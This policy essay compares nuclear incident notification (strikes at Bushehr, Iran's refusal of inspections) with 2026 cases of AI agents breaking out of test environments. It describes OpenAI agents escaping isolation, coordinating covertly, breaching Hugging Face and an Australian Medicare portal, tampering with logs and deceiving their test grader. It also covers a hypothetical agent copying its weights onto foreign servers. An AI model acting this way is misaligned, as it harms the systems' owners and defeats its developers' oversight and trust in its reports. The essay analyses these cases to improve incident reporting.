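By 17 March Iran was communicating with the agency again. That evening a projectile hit the grounds of Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant. Iran told the agency the same day, reporting no damage to the plant and no injuries, according to Agence France-Presse (2026). The agency then confirmed that the projectile had destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor. Rosatom's head had already published the time and place of the strike, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. About 480 Rosatom employees were still in Iran.

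Iran reported further strikes at Bushehr on 24 March, 27 March and 4 April, according to an IAEA correction to its June report. The strike on 27 March was the third in ten days. Iran said the reactor was undamaged and running normally and nothing had leaked, Liberal.gr reported. Iran also told the agency about attacks that day on a heavy-water plant at Khondab and on a plant at Ardakan that makes uranium concentrate. On 4 April Iran said a fragment had killed a guard and the blast had affected a building, according to UN News (2026). Two days later the agency confirmed the recent impacts from its own analysis of satellite images. One was 75 metres from the edge of the site, Reuters (2026) reported, but the plant itself was undamaged.

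These reports were true as far as outsiders could check, and Iran sent at least the first within hours. Like most of Ukraine's reports, they probably went beyond what the Early Notification Convention required.

But, again as in Ukraine, these reports are weak evidence that the government would report an accident it had caused. A government that hides its mistakes would also have sent these four messages. Each described an attack by an enemy, which supported Iran's demand that the board condemn the attacks. The news that nothing had leaked reassured people in Iran and neighbouring countries. Keeping quiet would have achieved little, since Russian engineers were at the plant and the damage was visible in satellite images. The attackers also learned hardly anything from the messages that they couldn't see from above.

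If an Iranian air-defence missile had instead fallen back onto the site, or an exhausted operator had damaged the fuel during an air raid, reporting it would have embarrassed the government during a war and helped its enemies argue that Iran could not run a reactor safely. Iran is not known to have reported such an accident, but none is known to have happened, so the events at Bushehr don't show that Iran would conceal one.

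### Renewed fighting and the missing uranium

The agency inspected Bushehr from 1 to 3 June 2026, although the war had not formally ended. According to Najafi, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad later that month, and the United States resumed its attacks three weeks afterwards. Today.az's *IAEA* (2026) reports that Grossi said on 10 July that the agency had not confirmed any attack on the Bushehr plant itself, only in its vicinity. Najafi later told the board that the attackers had again bombed nuclear facilities, but did not say which ones. No message from Iran to the agency about the July strikes appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Iran reported them as promptly as it had in March.

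In February the government called normal inspections inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that in August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, refused to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved. In September Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, went further and called safe access "materially impossible". He said that the agency had itself stopped inspections and withdrawn its staff for safety reasons, and that the aggressors were to blame for the consequences.

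The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevented inspections and that a state may not suspend its safeguards duties under any circumstances. But their joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), acknowledged that safety concerns had affected the agency's work. That month the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

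Najafi's argument is reasonable for the weeks of bombing. It is weaker for the quieter months, when inspectors visited Bushehr twice, although a bombed tunnel is more dangerous to inspect than an intact power plant. It also does not explain why Iran sent no written report, which nobody had to enter a damaged site to write. If the uranium was under rubble, Iran could have said so. His legal argument is awkward too, because he insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations but relied on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend them.

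In November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in an interview that Iran would not admit inspectors until the war had ended for good and its conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This refusal is hard to reconcile with Najafi's claim that Iran was simply unable to comply. Gharibabadi also suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

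This suspicion is self-serving but not absurd. An inspection of Fordow could show whether American bombs had reached the underground halls, and the agency reports to a board on which the United States sits. Disclosing where the uranium was could also give the attackers their next target. Iran's military reasons for secrecy are therefore more convincing than its claim that compliance was impossible.

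By 19 November Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the uranium. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran denies that it wants a bomb. But a government would stay silent whether it was protecting its uranium from air strikes or keeping it for a weapon, and without inspections other states can't tell which Iran is doing.

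## The AI incidents of 2026: who noticed and who was told

Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium a few days before the first war, so other governments at least knew what to ask about. Nobody keeps a similar inventory of the AI agents that companies train and test. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, outsiders usually learn of it only if the victim notices or the developer reports it.

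In 2026, agents from three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did this during training or tests. A dash in the table marks a date that is not firmly established.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Victim's discovery | Message to the victim or its government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 13 July at the latest | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
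| OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | – | – | – | September, after a press report |

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The earliest was at least three months old by then. Google took about four months to confirm its case, and did so only after journalists had reported it. Anthropic's breaches began a month before the Google case, although bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news story, calls the Google case the first known of its kind. The two OpenAI cases are much better documented.

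### Hugging Face, July

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, looked for material that would help them pass the test, and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

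Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them.

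OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigated and on 20 July found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had left behind, so they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on an outside service that OpenAI had just discovered in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, told Hugging Face that day and went public the next.

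So OpenAI was quick once it understood what had happened. It had missed several chances to understand earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made these the main news of the technical report:

- On or around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
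- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, and they shut it down. The next day OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software, about a flaw in it.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the day after.

The leaders responsible for responding to incidents at OpenAI did not realize at the time that agents were coordinating through a message board, even though people below them had seen it. Chernobyl's managers passed false information upwards, whereas the information at OpenAI seems to have been accurate, but nobody combined it. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to design monitoring that would catch a past incident than monitoring that will catch a new one.

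This was a loss of control on the looser definition, because OpenAI's limits on the agents had failed and its staff didn't know. But it was still possible to stop them. Responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of models involved, but on 29 July it found one more copy running.

### The message to Canberra

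The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search its records for other misbehaviour by its agents, and it found that one had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and got past the portal's restrictions. This happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

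OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the breach. OpenAI can therefore claim it did not know about the breach for only about the first 55 of those 84 days.

OpenAI's message was a five-paragraph email signed "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The company sent it at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to a public address for reporting security flaws. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" but explained that its model had used the flaw to read files, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

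| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September | The email arrives and nobody reads it |
| 11 September | Staff find it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the impact as low, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
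| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and his deputy, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Albanese complained about both the delay and the manner of the notification. He was right on both counts, but his own officials took another nine days to pass the news from the inbox to his office. ANAO, the national audit office, has found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency had a security centre that worked around the clock, much like a contact point under the nuclear rules, but OpenAI's email did not go there.

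OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Gorbachev gave much the same reason for his delay in 1986. OpenAI now favours the Early Notification Convention's approach of giving a bare notice first and details later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff had chosen the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

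The month's delay left a government website open to attack, a risk that the argument over manners tends to obscure. OpenAI knew of the flaw, and the portal stayed online until 15 September, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. By Marles's account, Altman did not mention the breach. He may have chosen not to, or his security team may not have told him.

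Australian officials were also reluctant to publicise the breach immediately. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement", while a ministerial aide worried that the company might announce the breach first. The portal had already been offline for three days by then, and repairs justify only a short silence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government also ordered a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November and did not publish the findings. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

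No state notified another during these events, although the nuclear convention would require a state to do so after an accident, even at a privately run plant. An American company wrote to an Australian agency, and Information Age's timeline up to 19 September includes no message from Washington.

### Who could play Forsmark's part?

At the hearing Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The Australian agency noticed nothing for twelve weeks, whereas fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 set off alarms at a Swedish power station within about two days. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, although some of them may have noticed something themselves.

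Hugging Face's role was the closest to Forsmark's. It noticed the intrusion in its own records and announced it without waiting for an explanation, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence. The search of old records that followed turned up the Australian case. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the inquiry that after the Hugging Face incident the company had also reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

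The victim's logs, the automatic records of who connected to a system and what they did there, are the obvious place to look for a breach. Services Australia evidently had some, since its staff checked OpenAI's account against them in September, but nobody had spotted the breach in them before then. In July, a month after the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advised organisations to collect such logs in one place and analyse them promptly. This would help, but a brief intrusion that damages nothing is hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. The intrusion at Hugging Face was far larger and lasted days.

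Logs are also harder to pool than air filter readings. European laboratories readily shared their measurements of the ruthenium cloud in 2017, but the owners of machines that an agent has accessed have commercial and legal reasons to keep their logs private.

Cloud and network companies can see which account rented a machine, how much it is used and what it connects to, across many customers. But those customers run all sorts of programs, and heavy automated traffic is normal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a system that one customer had left open on Modal, a cloud company. Modal's technical chief, quoted by Willison (2026), stressed that the platform had not been compromised. He was probably right, and Modal may have had little to notice except a customer's program doing a lot of work. The agents' traffic also ran through several other services, whose operators each saw only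 their own part of it. JFrog had some information too, because OpenAI told it about the software flaw five days before the break-in. But knowing about a flaw in its product would not have shown JFrog that somebody's agents were loose.

Outside evaluators can read the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and their written reasoning, which no victim can see. Two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping such systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI after the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR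 investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

These researchers found out a great deal, but they could not have raised the alarm because they arrived after it had been raised. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and redacted parts of their report. They wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. Their position resembled that of the IAEA's experts at Zaporizhzhia. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a quicker, narrower one first to establish the basic facts. Evaluators who worked permanently inside a company might notice an escape as it happened and report it, if they had access to the monitoring data and the right to contact someone outside.

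Intelligence services could in principle do more than any of these. They intercept traffic between networks and may have informants in a foreign laboratory or ministry. No service is known to have found any of the four cases first, and the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the Medicare breach from Services Australia, five days after the email. But a service that did find an incident first might keep quiet, as the CIA did about Kyshtym.

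That leaves people inside the companies, and the press. Journalists made Google's case public. A leak can reveal an accident that no instrument detected, but it depends on one person being willing to talk, and people who work on secret military systems risk prison if they do.

### Accident or attack?

An organisation that finds an AI agent in its network has to establish that it is dealing with an AI, whose it is, and whether anyone intended the intrusion. The Swedes who detected the Chernobyl fallout in 1986 did not have to ask whether someone had sent it deliberately.

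Hugging Face recognised within days that the intruder was an AI, because tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend do not look like the work of a person at a keyboard. The name of OpenAI's server was a strong clue to whose AI it was, but not proof, since an intruder may be using a machine it has broken into. The two companies settled the question within a day of comparing notes, because each had evidence that the other could recognise. They were on good terms, and OpenAI was a customer. Rivals would find the same exchange much more awkward, because each would have to show the other how much it could see.

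Intention was the hardest thing to establish, because criminals and spies also steal credentials, copy private code and secure continued access. Some signs were odd, such as an interest in test material that has little value to a thief. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, but a careful spy would do the same. The best evidence that nobody had ordered an attack was in OpenAI's records, which showed what task the agents had been working on.

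Even those records need careful reading. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents tried to deceive the program that scored their test, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer can therefore report in good faith and still be wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face both corrected their accounts in the weeks after the incident. Dubach argues that dated corrections do not mean that the reporting failed, and that changing the claims silently would have been the real failure. That is sensible, although a suspicious reader could see every correction as another lie.

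Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Australia also accepted that the Medicare breach was an accident, on evidence that came almost entirely from OpenAI. Both had good reason to believe the company, which had admitted something embarrassing and offered its data. But a government caught in an intrusion it had ordered could also claim it was an accident, and the victim's logs would often be consistent with that claim.

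### Friendly victims and limited harm

OpenAI had much less to lose by disclosing the incidents than a government at war would have. The United States was fighting Iran for part of that summer, but the tests had nothing to do with the war, so no general had to explain what the agents had been built for. The victims were another American technology company and an agency of an allied government. Albanese called the Medicare hack minor, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for it. The Australian police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

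The cases are also a weak guide because the harm was small. Nobody in Australia needed urgent protection in June, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited 29 days if its agent had been disrupting hospitals. It might have called within the hour, or it might have consulted its lawyers for longer, since admitting to serious harm would have exposed it to serious claims.

These are only the cases that somebody found. In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of old data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's review goes back to November 2025. A developer that kept poorer records, or chose not to search them, would have had nothing to report.

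## Rules for reporting AI incidents, and the channel between Washington and Beijing

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because Australia had no rule setting a deadline for AI developers to report incidents. Other governments have begun to write such rules. The rules also matter for warnings between states, since a government can't pass on information its companies haven't given it.

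### Who must tell a government

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

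The act sets no deadline in days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 does. A developer that signs the code promises a first report within two days of learning that its model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks. The five-day category includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's computers, apparently even if nobody is harmed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

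California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might have qualified in July because they tried to tamper with logs, but the company could have argued that the risk of catastrophe had not risen much. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers less time to report incidents.

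China has no equivalent duty for a developer whose agent escapes. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content they find on their services. Its general rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, are more relevant. They set deadlines in hours, much shorter than the Western ones, and allow an incomplete first report. But the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign hospital might not have to tell anyone.

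| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office in Brussels | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outside the act if their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| California's SB 53 | Injury, death or catastrophe; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation | Lawful federal activity falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk |
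| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No duty on the armed forces |
| China's cyber incident rules | Damage to a network or its data above set levels | 1 to 4 hours | Internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Heavier for concealment, lighter or none for operators who took precautions and reported | The military sets its own rules |

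Most of the Western deadlines are too long for a report to serve as a warning. A program can copy itself in minutes, so a report filed after fifteen days mainly helps officials understand what went wrong. The two-day and 24-hour deadlines are more useful, but they apply only once infrastructure has failed or someone's life is in danger.

The military exclusion in these AI rules is also wider than the one in the Early Notification Convention, which covers reactors on warships. None of the AI rules requires an army to report an accident with its own system. A company that sells one model to both the public and the armed forces might have to report a failure in public use but not one in military use, even if the same flaw caused both.

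At the end of November 2026, the United States still appeared to have no federal law requiring AI developers to report a loss of control. A listed company that suffers a serious cyberattack must tell its investors within four business days of judging it material, but that rule is meant to protect investors and doesn't require a developer to tell the government that its agent has broken into someone else's network. Trump has given mixed signals on regulation. In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, while Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced development. After his November trip to China, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

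Without a federal duty to report, a company in San Francisco would report an incident to California's emergency office in Sacramento, which may forward the report to Washington but doesn't have to. Before a warning could reach a foreign government, someone in Washington would have to recognise that the incident mattered to that country and know whom to call there. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would each need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. He is right about the order, but the two governments announced a channel before building the domestic reporting systems that would supply it with information.

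### How the channel came about

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden, but announced no agreement. The present talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing two years later. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 14 May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The following week China's foreign ministry confirmed the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

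The subject in May was misuse of AI, but by September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it also included accidents. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover American export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

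The meeting in Manhattan was part of a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later described it as the countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The officials responsible for the AI channel therefore also negotiate tariffs.

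Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. According to the American account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. The White House also said the next exchange in the wider dialogue would take place "by November 2026".

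The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the channel seventh of eight items. It says the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and that the next exchange would be "in November 2026". The two governments' texts differ only in the name of the technology and a preposition. Such close agreement is unusual for them, though it is easier to reach when the sentence commits neither to anything specific.

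The leaders differed more in their statements surrounding the agreement. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him saying that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened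 its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article mentions neither the incident channel nor any agreement about weapons.

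The American account came mainly from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as ruling out any "major military operation" without a person involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it.

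Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. There is a precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's published account of their meeting. What Bessent described would cover far more decisions, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

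In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Frudd quotes him as adding that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from those models. This was wrong, since American AI agents had carried out the best-known attack of the year. The claim could also discourage reporting, because a Chinese official deciding whether to disclose an escaped agent would have to expect the head of the American negotiating team to use the admission as proof that Chinese models are dangerous.

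United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of talks for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the governments go beyond the channel and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is working.

### What is settled

Both governments have said publicly that there will be a channel for incidents, and they have named the people leading the talks. Almost everything that would make the channel useful is still undecided.

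Washington and Beijing have not published a threshold for reporting. The written texts refer only to "incidents", while Bessent spoke of serious ones. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Triolo told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an agent that enters websites or other internet resources in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

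The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. Chan's test would keep the line free for emergencies, but the warning would often come too late. Triolo's would bring earlier warnings, but so many that officials might stop reading them carefully. A better rule might be to send a warning when an agent is active on machines in the other country and its developer can't reliably stop it, even if it has done no damage. This rule would exclude the Medicare breach, which a letter to the website's owner could deal with.

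The governments have not said who will staff the channel either. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical people, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Trade negotiators can't judge whether a program is still spreading. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The staff would therefore need to be able to interpret log files and reach their country's leader at any hour. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers solved a simpler version of this problem, because a missile launch notice needs little interpretation.

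Deciding what to include in a warning is harder still. To find and remove an escaped agent, the other country would need the addresses of the machines it was using, a way to recognise its files, a list of the passwords it had stolen and a description of the software flaws it exploited. If nobody had repaired those flaws, the recipient's spies could use the same description to break into computers in the sender's country. The sender could share the addresses first and withhold the flaws until the software's makers had fixed them, but the agent would keep exploiting the flaws in the meantime. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, and that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

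There is no public information about what happens after a warning. The recipient has no stated duty to answer, shut down servers or share what it finds, and the sender has not promised to allow any checks. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, Christopher LaRoche welcomed the idea of a hotline but found it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. OpenAI's own records settled the question of intent for Hugging Face, but a government would be reluctant to open such records to a rival.

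The published sentences neither include nor exclude military systems. The two armed forces are negotiating separately. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua, and a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that meeting, as well as talks about encounters between ships and aircraft, but does not mention AI. If an agent escaped from a Chinese or American cyber unit, the officers involved would presumably know about the military line, but the technical procedure for AI incidents, once there is one, would belong to the trade negotiators' channel.

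The link to trade helps because Bessent and He talk often and both want the talks to continue, but it also exposes the channel to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has cut lines of communication before. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Six months later, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical line would be harder to cut off by not answering if officials tested it every few hours, as the Americans and Russians do with theirs.

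Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. That seems too pessimistic about the practical details, since neither country would give up any lead in AI by agreeing on a telephone number, a message format and a monthly test.

### An agent on foreign servers

A hypothetical case shows what the existing rules and the main proposals would achieve. Suppose an American company is testing an agent that no customer has used yet. One night the agent uses stolen passwords to copy itself onto forty rented servers, some in Germany and some in China. The company notices in the morning and stops every copy it can find. Nobody has been hurt, but the company can't tell how many copies are left.

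How easily the company can stop the copies depends on what has escaped. If the copies are small programs that still send their requests to a model on the company's own computers, the company can cut off their access. If the agent has taken the model's weights, the copies can run without the company, which has then lost its most reliable way to stop them.

A company that had signed the EU code would probably have to report the loss of the weights to Brussels within five days, though it might argue that the act doesn't yet apply to a model it has never put on the European market. California's law would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the company or put lives at risk. The Chinese server companies would have to report to their own authorities only if the damage was large enough, and a few misused accounts would not meet that threshold. None of these rules would get a warning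 to Beijing on the first day.

One group of proposals would set escalation thresholds in advance. These are the signs that a company should report an incident to its government, and that the government should then report it to other states. The reporting criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested are one example. Good thresholds would use what the developer can observe itself, which in this example means copies outside its control, servers in other countries and a failed attempt to shut them down. The company knew all three by the first morning, long before anyone could have counted deaths or financial losses.

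But the developer would still count the copies itself, and it would have an interest in finding few. The Early Notification Convention similarly lets the state that had the accident judge how serious it is. An international response also needs a body to receive the warning. The IAEA passes nuclear warnings on to every government, but no organization does this for AI.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (Alejandro Ortega, 2025) starts with domestic law. It would require companies to write a "national security case" before deploying an advanced system, to notify a government agency of incidents, and to let that agency take part in correcting their safety procedures. Ortega modelled this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A written case would help here, because a company that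 had told the government its agent couldn't spread would find it harder to describe forty copies abroad as a minor incident.

Ortega's regime applies only after deployment, though, and this agent was still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Developers now run agents for long periods on real tasks before any customer sees them, so a reporting duty that begins at deployment would miss some of the most important accidents. The regime also requires companies to report only to the government of their own country. That government would learn about the servers in Germany and China and could decide to keep that information to itself.

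The RAND report by Somani and colleagues covers how to prepare to detect a loss of control, alert the right people and contain the system. In the example, this preparation would help more than anything else on the first morning. Officials who had practised with cloud companies would know whom to ask for a list of accounts opened with the stolen passwords, and could have the servers in friendly countries shut down within hours. But they could not order a Chinese company to shut down its servers. They would need someone in Beijing to believe their request and act on it, and the incident channel could help with that in a way no domestic plan can.

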